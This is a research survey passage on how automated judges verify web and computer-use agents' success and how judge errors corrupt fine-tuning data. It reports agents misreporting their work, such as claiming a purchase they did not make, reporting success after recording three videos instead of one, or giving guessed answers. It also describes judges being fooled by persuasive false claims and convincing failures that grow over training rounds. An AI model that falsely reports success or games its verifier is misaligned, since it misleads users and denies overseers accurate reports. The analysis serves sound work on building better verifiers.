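Even a perfectly attentive judge cannot always tell whether an agent succeeded, because the evidence may never have appeared on the screen. Rosset and colleagues describe a task about UPS pick-up points in which the agent listed plausible services for each location, but no page it visited showed them. In a house-cleaning task, the agent selected weekly cleaning on one platform and then recommended a provider from a different source, without confirming that this provider cleans weekly. Both answers might be right, but the judge can establish only that they are unsupported, so the designer has to decide whether an unsupported answer counts as a failure.

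In other trajectories, the evidence appeared on only one of many screens. One agent had to report how much an image-captioning model improved on earlier ones. It opened the paper, whose abstract gives 2.8%, but reported 6.2%. A judge that sees only the last few screenshots may miss the abstract, while one that sees them all has to find a single number in a long record. Rosset and colleagues give 47 screenshots as typical. Giving a judge more material can also lower its precision. When Lù and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini both the last screenshot and the accessibility tree, it was less precise than with the screenshot alone.

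Judges make more mistakes on long tasks. Sun and colleagues found that on trajectories from OSWorld, the accuracy of eight judges fell from 76% to 57% once an attempt passed 16 steps, and their false positive rate rose from 20% to 37%. But on the team's own trajectories, varying the number of recent screenshots from one to sixteen changed accuracy by only two or three points, in no consistent direction. These results could both hold if the missing evidence is on an early page that even sixteen recent screenshots leave out.

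The agent's own report is another source of error, but judges can't simply ignore it. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, removing all of the agent's reasoning and actions from the input lowered accuracy by 7.2 points and changed 22.7% of the verdicts. The loss was several times larger on websites, because the record of what the agent typed often contains information that the last screenshots can't show. But the same text may contain a false claim of success, and the judges accepted many such claims even though the prompt warned that they could be wrong. Removing only the reasoning and keeping the list of actions lowered accuracy by 1.8 points, which may be acceptable if the agent has learned to write persuasively.

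Sometimes the task is ambiguous. If a user asks where a conference is taking place and it has a main venue and a smaller second one, it's unclear whether an answer that names only the main venue is complete, and more screenshots won't help a judge decide. Sun and colleagues had people check about 1,500 draft tasks and kept about 800, after removing those that were ambiguous, impossible to answer, or unrelated to what the software contained. Few training pipelines can check their tasks this carefully, so their judges probably face more ambiguity than the judges in this test did.

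Finally, a website may block the agent with a CAPTCHA or a login page, which can leave the task unfinished even if the agent made no mistakes. Sun and colleagues count an attempt as failed if the block persists, but not if the agent gets past it. Judges occasionally reject an attempt because of a block that the agent overcame.

### What counts as success

These cases show that "success" needs a definition. Rosset and colleagues count a task as successful if a reasonable user would consider it done. An agent that reports a price of $5.95 as $6 still succeeds, but one that finds the maps a user asked for and never lists them in its answer fails.

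Other cases are more debatable, such as when a user asks for a restaurant table through Resy and the agent books it through OpenTable. The researchers assume that the user mainly wants the table and is flexible about the platform unless the request indicates otherwise. But this user did name a platform, perhaps because of a gift card or a loyalty account. If the judge accepts the booking, training on it will also teach the agent to treat a named website as only a suggestion. Assuming flexibility would be a dangerous default for an agent that handles people's money.

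If the oat flakes are out of stock and the agent reports this, it has behaved well but hasn't completed the purchase. Rosset and colleagues record such an attempt as a failed outcome but give the agent credit for its conduct. A filter based only on outcome would discard the attempt and, like Patel and colleagues' filter, leave the agent with no training examples of reporting failure. If the task instead asks the agent to buy the oat flakes or report that they are unavailable, the honest report counts as a success and the filter can keep it.

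Rewarding a correct answer may also be a mistake. Under Sun and colleagues' rules, an agent fails if it answers from memory or by guessing, even if the answer is right. This strictness makes sense for training because prices and opening hours change, so an agent that has learned to answer from memory will eventually be wrong. A user with a single question, though, might not care where the answer came from.

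### Whether people agree

All of these measurements treat human labels as the truth, but people disagree about success too. Researchers often measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two annotators agree. The chance agreement $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each accepted and rejected at random, in the same proportions as in their actual judgments. Suppose two people judge 100 attempts and each accepts 20. By chance they would agree on about 68, because both reject most attempts. If they actually agree on 84, kappa is $(0.84 - 0.68)/(1 - 0.68) = 0.5$. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

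Rosset and colleagues hired outside annotators to label 106 trajectories on Online-Mind2Web tasks, with at least two annotators per trajectory. After practising on ten examples, the annotators disagreed about the outcome of 22 trajectories, for a kappa of 0.57. They then saw the verdicts and reasons of the team's automatic verifier and could revise their labels. Disagreements fell to 18, but kappa also fell, to 0.53.

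The annotators changed 34 verdicts, 31 of them from success to failure. When two people both reject most attempts, they agree more often by chance. The reported figures imply that chance agreement rose from about 52% to 64%, which more than offset the drop in disagreements.

The annotators may have changed their verdicts because they had missed real failures or because they deferred to the verifier. At least some of the changes were real corrections. In one task, the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It had set the right filters, so an annotator was inclined to trust its choice until the verifier flagged a cheaper car in the same list. But the study did not test annotators with deliberately faulty reasons, so it can't show how often they would have accepted them.

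Agreement was higher in the other two projects. A second annotator agreed with 89.3% of the labels that Lù and colleagues checked, all for one agent on WebArena. If both annotators accepted about 42% of attempts, as the original labels did, kappa would be about 0.78. WebArena's tasks have more definite answers than tasks on live sites, which may explain part of the difference. In *OSReward*, all three annotators agreed on 75% of trajectories. When senior reviewers re-examined 373 candidates for the hard subset, they found 18 labels that were simply wrong.

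Another team may apply a different standard even when agreement within one team is high. An expert working with Rosset and colleagues re-checked 30 attempts that AgentRewardBench labels as successes and rejected 8. In one rejected attempt, the task was to open the listing whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but the agent opened one with a phone screenshot. With only 30 attempts and one expert, the true rejection rate could plausibly be from about 14% to 44%.

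If about 27% of the labelled successes fail the stricter standard, a judge that applied that standard perfectly would have a recall of only about 73% against the original labels. Some of the successes that Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 appeared to miss may therefore have been failures that the original annotators overlooked. A lenient judge's score would also be too high, because accepting those attempts counts as correct under the original labels.

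## What wrongly accepted trajectories do to training

When a judge accepts a failed trajectory, fine-tuning teaches the agent to repeat the failure. For example, training on the cereal attempt that ended with the wrong box makes the agent more likely to skip the sorting step. A few such examples among many good ones may do little harm, but their share is largest on hard tasks, and it can grow when the retrained agent generates the next round of training data.

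### Why precision falls on hard tasks

The precision formula is easier to interpret in terms of odds. With $s$ for the base success rate, $r$ for recall and $f$ for the false positive rate, it becomes

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{r}{f}\cdot\frac{s}{1-s}$$

Filtering therefore multiplies the odds of success by $r/f$. The ratio is about 3 for WebJudge and 68 for the rubric-based verifier that Rosset and colleagues built, going by their measurements on 140 trajectories:

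| Base success rate | Precision with WebJudge ($r=0.67$, $f=0.22$) | Precision with the rubric-based verifier ($r=0.68$, $f=0.01$) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 99% |
| 10% | 25% | 88% |
| 2% | 6% | 58% |

Both verifiers accept about two thirds of the successful trajectories, so nearly all of the difference comes from their false positive rates. The 1% rate is uncertain, though, because the reported figures imply that only about 60 of the 140 trajectories failed, which means at most one was wrongly accepted. On a second set of 106 trajectories, the false positive rates were 40% for WebJudge and 8% for the rubric-based verifier. With the recall measured on that set, precision at a 10% success rate would be about 20% for WebJudge and 49% for the rubric-based verifier.

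Designers can also raise precision by sampling from an agent that succeeds more often. *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes using a closed frontier agent to generate training data for a smaller one, because fewer of its attempts fail and have to be discarded.

### Why more attempts can make it worse

Suppose an agent attempts each of four tasks 64 times, with the same chances of success as in the earlier example, but the judge now has 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate.

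| Chance of success per attempt | Accepted successes | Accepted failures | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 46.1 | 0.3 | 99% |
| 0.3 | 15.4 | 2.2 | 87% |
| 0.02 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 25% |
| 0 | 0 | 3.2 | 0% |

A perfect verifier would reject all 64 attempts at the impossible task, so none would enter the training data. This verifier accepts 5% of failures, so the chance that it accepts at least one of the 64 is $1-0.95^{64}$, or 96%. Impossible tasks are common in automated pipelines and made up perhaps a quarter of the tasks in the full InSTA run.

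Precision over all four tasks is about 88%, because the easy tasks supply most of the accepted trajectories. A cap of four trajectories per task removes most of the easy tasks' trajectories but almost none of the hard tasks', so precision falls to about 59%. The cap still keeps the easy tasks from dominating the data, but it makes the judge's false positive rate matter much more.

In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for mathematical reasoning. If a verifier never rejects a correct answer and accepts a share $\rho$ of the answers to a question, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

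$$\frac{f\,(1-\rho)}{(1-f)\,\rho}$$

The share of accepted answers that are wrong rises as the verifier accepts fewer answers. With $f$ at 5%, about 16% of accepted answers are wrong if the verifier accepts one answer in four, and 79% are wrong if it accepts one in sixteen. In the second case, the verifier accepts 6.25% of answers, only slightly more than the 5% it would accept if every answer were wrong.

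The researchers also had human experts re-check accepted answers. The experts found that 28% were wrong when a question needed two attempts to produce both an accepted and a rejected answer, 35% when it needed three or four, and 49% when it needed five to eight. Two language models did the same check, and one found about half as many errors as the experts and the other about a quarter, so a second automatic judge would have made the data seem much more accurate than it was.

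More sampling did not help Rao and colleagues' preference training either. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 21.7% on five mathematics tests when trained on pairs from two attempts per question, and 20.7% with sixteen attempts, which yielded three times as many pairs. They attribute this to lucky guesses with faulty reasoning and to rare answers, which they argue force larger changes to the model. This comparison can't separate the two causes.

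The 96% figure assumes that the judge's errors on the 64 attempts are independent. They probably aren't, because an agent tends to fail at a task in the same way, and a judge given similar evidence tends to repeat its verdict. At the other extreme, the judge might accept every failure on one impossible task in twenty and none on the rest. The false positive rate would still be 5%, and an impossible task would add 3.2 failures on average, but one in twenty would add 64 and the rest would add none.

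In that case, a cap cuts the average to 0.2 failures per impossible task, compared with about 2.8 if errors are independent. But the remaining failures are more harmful, because four copies of the same shortcut all train the model to take it, whereas unrelated mistakes pull the model in different directions.

### Several rounds with fixed error rates

Suppose after each round of training, the agent reproduces the mix of trajectories the judge accepted. Its new success rate then equals the precision of the data it was just trained on. If the judge's error rates never change, every round multiplies the odds of success by $r/f$. With WebJudge's rates, an agent that starts at 10% would reach 25%, 51%, 76% and 91% in four rounds. Even with a judge that accepts 60% of successes and 40% of failures, the agent would eventually become nearly perfect.

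The gradient gives the same encouraging answer. If the judge's verdict $\hat R(\tau)$ depends only on whether the trajectory truly succeeded, its average value is $f$ for a failure and $r$ for a success, or $f+(r-f)R(\tau)$ in general. The constant $f$ drops out because the imitation gradients of a model's own unfiltered attempts average to zero, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta}\big[\hat R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\tau\mid g)\big] = (r-f)\,\nabla_\theta s_\theta(g)$$

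On average, then, the first training step still points towards true success and is only shorter than it would be with a perfect verifier. With WebJudge's rates, it is 45% as long.

Both results depend on the judge being equally likely to accept every failed attempt. Real judges easily reject an attempt that crashed, but often accept one that ends with an order confirmation for the wrong product.

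### When some failures look like successes

Suppose an agent's attempts fall into three kinds. True successes initially make up 20% of attempts, and the judge accepts 80% of them. Plain failures, such as an attempt that stops on an error page, make up 75%, and the judge accepts 5% of them. Convincing failures, such as the order for the wrong cereal, make up the remaining 5%, and the judge accepts 90% of them. The judge can accept convincing failures more often than true successes because some successes end on a page that doesn't confirm what happened.

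After each round, the agent again reproduces the accepted mix:

| Rounds of training | True successes | Plain failures | Convincing failures | Success rate according to the judge | Judge's false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 75% | 5% | 24.3% | 10% |
| 1 | 66% | 15% | 19% | 70.3% | 51% |
| 2 | 75% | 1% | 24% | 81.6% | 86% |
| 3 | 74% | 0.1% | 26% | 82.6% | 90% |
| 4 | 71% | under 0.1% | 29% | 82.9% | 90% |

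At the start, this judge has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%. If those rates stayed fixed, true success would rise to 66% after the first round, 94% after the second and 99% after the third. The first round matches that prediction. By the second, the obvious failures are nearly gone, and the judge can't detect most of those that remain. Its false positive rate therefore rises, even though the judge itself hasn't changed.

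After $n$ rounds, each kind of trajectory has a share proportional to its starting share times $a^n$, where $a$ is its acceptance rate. The ratio of convincing failures to true successes therefore grows by a factor of $0.9/0.8$, or 12.5%, per round, and after about twelve rounds the agent produces the two equally often. The judge's estimate of the success rate cannot show this shift, because it never falls. If the kinds have shares $x_i$ and acceptance rates $a_i$, one round changes the estimate from $\sum x_i a_i$ to $\sum x_i a_i^2 / \sum x_i a_i$, which is always at least as large.

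The numbers are invented, and the model is highly simplified. A real agent doesn't reproduce its training data exactly, attempts don't fall into three fixed kinds, and training on successes can teach skills that turn both kinds of failure into successes. New tasks in each round would also change the mix. The decline in true success depends on the judge accepting a larger share of convincing failures than of successes. If it accepted 70% of convincing failures instead of 90%, successes would slowly replace them.

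Some evidence suggests that the false positive rate rises as agents improve. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had one fixed model check answers to school mathematics problems from models of different sizes. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a 0.5-billion-parameter model and 55% of those from a 14-billion-parameter model. Larger models also make fewer mistakes, so the total number of accepted mistakes need not rise, but the mistakes they do make are harder to spot.

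*DataTrace* (2026) reports a similar pattern for agents that trace faults in data systems. A check on the final answer also accepts runs in which the agent guessed the cause from an error message without examining the evidence. Such runs made up 5.0% of all attempts by GPT-4o mini, 16.7% by GPT-5 mini and 26.7% by GPT-5. The increase came mainly from stronger models getting more answers right, since unsupported guesses made up between 27% and 33% of accepted runs for every model. With a fixed false positive rate, meaning the share of failed runs that the check accepts, the proportion of guesses among accepted runs would have fallen sharply as models improved. If unsupported answers count as failures, the figures imply that this rate rose from about 6% for the weakest model to over half for GPT-5.

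Rajput and colleagues also give a theory of the errors that remain after repeated training. In their set-up, a stronger model corrects every answer that the verifier rejects, and a small model trains on the corrections. This can remove only the errors that the verifier detects, so the final error rate settles near the initial share of answers that were wrong but accepted. If 20% of answers were wrong at the start and the verifier accepted 40% of those, the error rate would settle near 8%.

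Rejection-sampling fine-tuning has no such anchor because it also trains on accepted failures. In the illustration, these rise from 8% of all attempts to 26% after four rounds.

Rajput and colleagues could not test the floor because their training made the small models worse with every teacher they tried. By the verifier's estimate, the error rate of the answers delivered to users stayed near 3%, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. This is evidence against monitoring a training loop with its own verifier. However, they ran the experiment only once and attribute the damage mainly to training on hard, unfamiliar-looking corrections, so the result does not measure the effect of false positives.

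### Filtered against unfiltered training

Several teams have trained web agents both on all trajectories and on accepted ones only, which lets us compare a judge that makes this many mistakes with no filter at all. In the iPhone experiment by Pan and colleagues, the trained agent completed 6 additional tasks, and filtering accounted for 3 of them.

In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro attempt 3,000 synthetic tasks on WebArena's sites. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on the 2,322 attempts that a judge accepted. For each task, the judge was given a note on what a successful result should look like, written by the model that had explored the site and created the task.

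Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) collected one trajectory from each of 203,238 live websites for *BrowserForge*. They dropped attempts that didn't end properly, then had a model judge each remaining attempt from its last three screenshots. About 30% of the steps passed both filters. *TimeWarp* (2026) compares training on filtered and unfiltered data from a teacher agent, using three small models.

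| Experiment | Before training | Trained on all trajectories | Trained on accepted trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lù and Reddy, WebArena | 31.0% | 37.0% | 41.5% |
| Tang and colleagues, Online-Mind2Web, judge only | 25.7% | 24.0% | 29.0% |
| *TimeWarp*, Qwen-3 4B | – | 38.1% | 38.5% |
| *TimeWarp*, Qwen-3 4B Thinking | – | 26.0% | 26.9% |
| *TimeWarp*, Llama-3.1 8B | – | 28.1% | 27.5% |

The first two gains from filtering, 17 tasks out of 381 and 15 out of 300, are small enough that chance could explain a good part of each. Tang and colleagues reached 33.3% with the full pipeline, but it also had another model rewrite the agent's reasoning in a uniform style, so the gain can't all be attributed to the filters. The rule about proper endings helped less than the judge did, and using that rule alone gave 27.0%.

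In one experiment, filtering out failures made the agent worse. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) reports 25.0% for a 24-billion-parameter model trained only on successful trajectories and 29.4% when the same model was trained on all of them. Its best recipe used partially successful trajectories. The paper's explanation is that a strict filter leaves less data and that a failed attempt can still contain many useful steps.

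Part of the disagreement probably comes from differences in who generated the data. When a stronger teacher supplies the trajectories, the student learns how to search, fill in forms and navigate menus even from the failed ones. In Lù and Reddy's experiment, training without any filter produced 6 of the 10.5 points gained. An agent that trains on its own attempts has no better example to copy, so it depends more on the filter.

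The proportion of failures also matters. If most of the teacher's attempts succeed, there is little to remove. In the *BrowserForge* data, however, most steps were rejected, and training on all the data gave no improvement.

The most striking result outside web browsing comes from software engineering. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) trained GLM-4.6 on 1,181 of its own attempts at chains of code changes. The model's average score on five benchmarks was 0.405 before training, 0.205 after training on unfiltered attempts, and 0.421 after training on filtered ones. On SWE-bench, which tests the repair of real software bugs, training on unfiltered attempts cut its score from 0.608 to 0.090.

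This result alone doesn't show that the filter is indispensable. Training a model on a fair sample of its own attempts should leave it roughly unchanged, so ordinary failures can't easily explain such a collapse. Something else about the unfiltered data, such as an unfamiliar format or runs that broke off early, may have caused much of it. The filter also used unusually good information. A model compared each attempt with the human developers' code change, and could send it back with comments up to three times before discarding it. The filtered data may therefore have contained better attempts as well as fewer bad ones.

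Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal-Universe*, found much smaller effects for agents that operate a computer by typing commands in a terminal. They trained a 27-billion-parameter model on a larger model's attempts, with and without filtering them by automatically written tests. On the easier tasks, where the teacher succeeded 72.3% of the time, the student scored 56.0% with all the data and 56.4% with the filtered data. On the harder tasks, where the teacher succeeded 49.2% of the time, the student scored 53.2% with all the data and 55.4% with the filtered data.

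Scores varied by two or three points between test runs, so even the second difference is uncertain. Its direction fits the idea that filtering matters more when more attempts fail. The filter also saved training time by halving the number of trajectories from the harder tasks.

### What each false positive costs

Comparing a filter with no filter doesn't reveal how much the filter's own mistakes cost. The cleanest measurement comes from programming tasks. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter model training sets of 1,300 programs it had written itself. They varied only the share that passed every test, then measured improvement on 470 new problems, averaged over 23 training runs:

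| Share of the training set that is correct | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7.39 |
| 87.5% | 6.32 |
| 75% | 5.37 |
| 50% | 3.59 |
| 25% | 1.89 |

The gain is almost exactly proportional to precision. Another test showed that wrong programs harm training, rather than just wasting places in the training set as the proportionality might suggest. Replacing a quarter of the correct programs with copies of the remaining correct ones caused no measurable loss, while replacing them with wrong programs caused a loss of 2.57 points.

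Missed successes did almost no harm by comparison. When the researchers hid three quarters of the correct programs for each problem but kept the training set the same size, the gain changed by only 0.03 points. This supports choosing a strict judge and sampling more, provided enough successes remain on every task, which may not be true of the hardest ones.

More sampling also clearly helped only with a strict filter. Increasing the attempts per problem from 8 to 32 added 1.62 points when a program had to pass every test. When the filter selected programs that passed at least half of the tests but not all, the same increase added 0.31 points, which could be due to chance. The strict filter with 8 attempts gave better results than the lenient one with 32.

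These results may not carry over directly to web agents. A shopping trajectory that ends with the wrong box may still consist mostly of good steps, which would make it less harmful than a program that is wrong as a whole. But the researchers used ordinary failures rather than ones that had fooled a judge, and they didn't repeat this experiment over several rounds. Convincing failures that share a pattern could do more damage than the proportional rule predicts.

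### Correcting for known error rates

If the judge's error rates are known, reinforcement learning can adjust for them. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, replaced the judge's verdict with a corrected reward:

$$\tilde R(\tau) = \frac{\hat R(\tau)-f}{r-f}$$

If the verifier has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%, the reward is about 1.29 for an accepted trajectory and about −0.14 for a rejected one. The average reward for a true success is then $0.8\times1.29-0.2\times0.14$, which is 1. For a failure, it is $0.1\times1.29-0.9\times0.14$, which is 0. Individual rewards are still wrong, but their averages match those of a perfect verifier.

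The researchers estimated the error rates from labelled attempts at tasks they kept out of training. They then used PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train a separate copy of the agent UI-TARS for each operating system. The judge was a 7-billion-parameter model that saw only the last screenshot.

| Test | Before training | Raw verdicts | Corrected rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| macOSWorld | 8.4% | 14.9% | 20.3% |
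| Windows Agent Arena | 33.1% | 35.7% | 44.2% |
| OSWorld | 28.3% | 41.8% | 43.2% |

Training with corrected rewards gave better results on all three tests, by an average of 5.1 points, but the reason is less clear. The formula subtracts the same number from every reward and then multiplies by a constant, which doesn't change the average direction of a policy gradient. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge this and note that reward scale can still affect PPO in practice. Some of the gain may therefore come from better-sized updates, which ordinary tuning might also have achieved.

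A filter that only keeps or drops trajectories cannot apply the correction. The accepted failures cancel out only because rejected failures get a small negative weight, so training makes their actions less likely. A filter gives every rejected trajectory a weight of zero, which leaves only the weight of 1.29 on each accepted trajectory. Because that weight is the same for successes and failures, it does not separate them.

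Negative weights have a drawback of their own, because they also train the model against successes that the judge missed. When Zhou, Jiang and colleagues trained with GRPO and marked a quarter of the correct programs as wrong, the model's own attempts during training scored 0.608, compared with 0.696 when the verdicts were right. The same kind of error had done almost no harm when they trained with a filter.

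A designer can also use known error rates more crudely, by dropping tasks whose acceptance rate is close to the judge's false positive rate, or giving them less weight. If a judge with a 5% false positive rate accepts only about 5% of the attempts at a task, there is little evidence that any of them succeeded. This filter removes many false positives, but it also loses some hard tasks that the agent had begun to solve.

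Neither method deals with convincing failures. In the illustration with three kinds of trajectory, the corrected reward would average 1 for a true success and 1.14 for a convincing failure, so the agent would still learn to prefer the failure. Measuring the error rates again after each round would at least expose the problem. After two rounds, the judge accepts 86% of failures and 80% of successes, so $r-f$ is negative. The formula would then penalise the trajectories that the judge accepts and reward the ones it rejects, so the judge would have to be replaced.

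## Verifiers that use rubrics or inspect the application's state

A judge has to reject attempts that look successful but aren't, such as a confirmed order for the wrong cereal, to keep them out of the training data. Researchers have tried to catch more of these failures by examining the recording more carefully, inspecting the device after the agent stops, and rebuilding websites so that a program can look up the right answer. Most of their experiments measure how well the verdicts match existing labels. Only the researchers who rebuilt websites also trained agents on the attempts that passed.

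### Two judges that read screenshots

The WebVoyager benchmark (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses a single GPT-4V prompt to judge whether an agent completed a task. The prompt contains the task, the agent's final answer and the last few screenshots. On attempts by WebVoyager's own agent, GPT-4V's verdicts matched people's 85.3% of the time.

Newer agents were harder to judge. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi et al., 2025) applied the same method to several agents' attempts at Online-Mind2Web tasks, and agreement was only 73.9% with GPT-4o as the judge and 78.7% with o4-mini. This was mainly because the agents' final answers contained false claims, which the judge often accepted as true. Agreement also dropped on long attempts, some of which had more than 100 screenshots.

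Their replacement, WebJudge, does not use the agent's final answer. A model first lists the task's key points, such as "the cheapest cereal in the category" and "order placed". It then describes each screenshot and rates its relevance from 1 to 5. Finally, it gives a verdict based on the key points, the most relevant screenshots and the list of actions. The agent's closing message therefore can't mislead the judge, but the judge also can't check an answer that the agent was supposed to report unless that answer appears among the actions.

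With o4-mini, WebJudge agreed with people 85.7% of the time. On the AgentRewardBench trajectories, its precision was 82.0%, compared with 69.8% for the best of the 12 judges in the original test, but its recall was fairly low. Xue and colleagues suggest using it as a filter for rejection-sampling fine-tuning but leave the training to future work.

### Scoring the recording against a rubric

Rosset and colleagues call their rubric-based verifier, published in April 2026, the Universal Verifier. They designed it so that no relevant screenshot would go unexamined. It works roughly as follows:

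1. A model writes a rubric from the task alone, without seeing the attempt. For the cereal errand, the criteria might be to find the cheapest cereal, put it in the cart and place the order.
2. A model rates every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion, and a program keeps the best few for each. The sorted list would support the first criterion and the order confirmation the last.
3. A model extracts the evidence from these screenshots. It also drops any criterion whose condition does not apply, such as a second choice to buy only if the first is out of stock.
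4. A model scores the rubric twice, first from the agent's written record and then with the screenshots. If they conflict, the screenshots count.
5. A separate pass looks for side effects that the user did not ask for, such as an extra box in the cart.
6. A model decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

Writing the rubric before scoring prevents a bias that Rosset and colleagues saw in early versions of their verifier. When a single model call did both, the model tended to choose criteria that the agent had already met. Rubrics can also be too demanding. One early version failed an agent that had found a concert and songs by the performers, because the rubric also required a ticket price and links that the user hadn't requested. They attribute about half of the improvement in agreement with human labels to better rubrics.

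The criteria should not overlap, so that a single mistake costs points only once. An agent that picks the wrong cereal loses the points for finding the cheapest one, but not the points for putting its choice in the cart. If $A$ is the set of criteria that apply, the process score is

$$r_{\text{proc}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in A} \text{points earned}_i}{\sum_{i \in A} \text{points available}_i}$$

The outcome is a separate yes-or-no verdict. With invented weights of 4, 2 and 4 points, four attempts at the errand might score as follows:

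| Attempt | Find the cheapest | Put it in the cart | Place the order | Process score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought the oat flakes | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1.0 | Success |
| Stopped at the cart | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.6 | Failure |
| Bought the wrong box | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0.6 | Failure |
| Found the checkout out of order and reported it | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1.0 | Failure |

The agent loses no process points for the broken checkout in the last row, which was outside its control, but the attempt still fails on outcome because the user didn't get the cereal. Filtering by outcome keeps only the first attempt, while filtering by process score would also keep the last.

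The table applies to tasks in which the user explicitly allowed the agent to pay. Without that permission, this verifier counts stopping just before payment as correct. On a task to find a face wash and "buy it on Amazon", its rubric required the agent to reach the payment step and stop there. Under that rule, the attempt that stopped at the cart would fail mainly because the agent claimed to have bought the cereal. A team that wants to train agents to complete purchases would have to include the permission in its tasks. Otherwise, the filter would favor agents that stop before paying.

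Rosset and colleagues compared the three judges on two sets of labelled trajectories from Fara-7B:

| Judge | Failures accepted, 140 trajectories | Successes missed, 140 trajectories | Failures accepted, 106 trajectories | Successes missed, 106 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebJudge | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| Universal Verifier | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

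The 1% figure is probably optimistic because the researchers used the 140 trajectories to develop the verifier, changing it over 32 experiments and measuring agreement each time. The people who labelled the trajectories also followed the team's own guidelines.

The labels for the 106 trajectories have a different problem, because outside annotators settled on them after seeing the Universal Verifier's verdicts and reasons. Measured against the labels they gave beforehand, the verifier accepted 5% of failures but rejected 62% of successes. The earlier labels aren't necessarily better, since the annotators had overlooked some real failures at first. But the annotators didn't see the other two judges' verdicts before settling on the final labels, so using those labels to compare the three is unfair to the other two.

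The Universal Verifier's false positive rate, which matters most for filtering, is low with either set of labels. However, the reported rates imply that only about 17 of the 106 attempts succeeded. By the precision formula, about 62% of the trajectories that the Universal Verifier accepted were true successes, compared with 30% for WebJudge and 22% for WebVoyager's judge. On tasks this hard for the agent, more than a third of the training data filtered by the Universal Verifier would still be failures.

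### How much of the improvement comes from a stronger model

The Universal Verifier ran on GPT-5.2, a stronger model than the other two judges used. Rosset and colleagues attribute its advantage to its design, because switching the older judges to GPT-5.2 made them miss many more successes. On the 106 trajectories, the switch cut WebJudge's false positive rate from 40% to 26% but raised the share of successes it missed from 12% to 29%.

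Their own tests with weaker models suggest a more mixed answer. These are the results on the 140 trajectories when the old and new designs use the same model:

| Model | Older judge | Failures accepted, older judge | Successes missed, older judge | Failures accepted, Universal Verifier | Successes missed, Universal Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | WebVoyager's | 45% | 24% | 36% | 12% |
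| o4-mini | WebJudge | 22% | 33% | 15% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 | WebVoyager's | 10% | 44% | 1% | 32% |
| GPT-5.2 | WebJudge | 7% | 57% | 1% | 32% |

The rubric design makes fewer mistakes of both kinds with every model. But with GPT-4o it still accepts over a third of failures, so the near-zero rate of accepted failures also depends on the stronger model.

The design also requires many model calls. A typical attempt with 47 screenshots took 65, though most can run at the same time and a smaller model can rate the screenshots.

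Replacing an older judge with the Universal Verifier would greatly change the training data. Of 594 attempts by Fara-7B at WebVoyager's tasks, WebVoyager's own judge accepted 74.6% and the Universal Verifier accepted 37.9%. People didn't label these attempts, and the Universal Verifier rejects many successes, so the true success rate may lie between the two figures.

Rosset and colleagues did not test whether training with the stricter selection produces a better agent. Awadallah and colleagues trained the Fara-1.5 models on live-web trajectories with a Universal Verifier process score of at least 0.8, but they also introduced a stronger teacher and new websites, so the improvement over Fara-7B can't be credited to the verifier.

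### Inspecting the device after the attempt

A recording of an agent's attempt does not always contain the evidence a verifier needs. For example, if an agent edits a document, the last screenshot would look the same whether or not the agent saved the changes. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) describes a verifier that is itself an agent. It starts when the attempt ends, and its tools can take new screenshots, read files and query apps' databases, but cannot change anything.

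VeriCUA first explores the device to learn which apps are installed and where they store their data. It then writes a rubric, chooses a check for each requirement, and uses the results to decide what to check next. Exploring before writing the rubric could bring back the bias that Rosset and colleagues avoided by writing theirs first. To limit this bias, VeriCUA allows a mandatory requirement only if the user's instruction justifies it. The verifier can use what it finds on the device to decide where to look for evidence, but not to add conditions for success.

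VeriCUA treats what the agent claimed differently from what a tool observed. The agent's statement that it placed an order is "asserted" evidence, which can prompt a check but cannot satisfy a requirement. A database query made after the attempt is "attested" evidence. One attested reading of stored data is enough to mark a requirement as met. Marking it as unmet takes two separate checks that contradict it, and anything else remains unknown. VeriCUA accepts the attempt if every mandatory requirement is met, rejects it if any is unmet, and otherwise gives no verdict.

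In a shop that runs on the researchers' own server, such a verifier could settle all three attempts at the cereal errand:

- For the first attempt, the orders table has a new order for oat flakes, and the products table confirms that no other cereal in the category costs less.
- For the second, the orders table has no new order, and neither does the customer's account history.
- For the third, there is a new order, but the products table lists a cheaper box than the one in it.

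A real retailer stores the order on its own servers, which these tools can't access. A confirmation page still open in the browser would count only as supporting evidence, so the verifier would probably have to abstain on all three.

In one of the team's examples, an agent was asked to record one video on a phone but recorded three and reported success. A prompted judge and an automatically written checking script both accepted the attempt. VeriCUA rejected it after finding the extra clips in the phone's media store.

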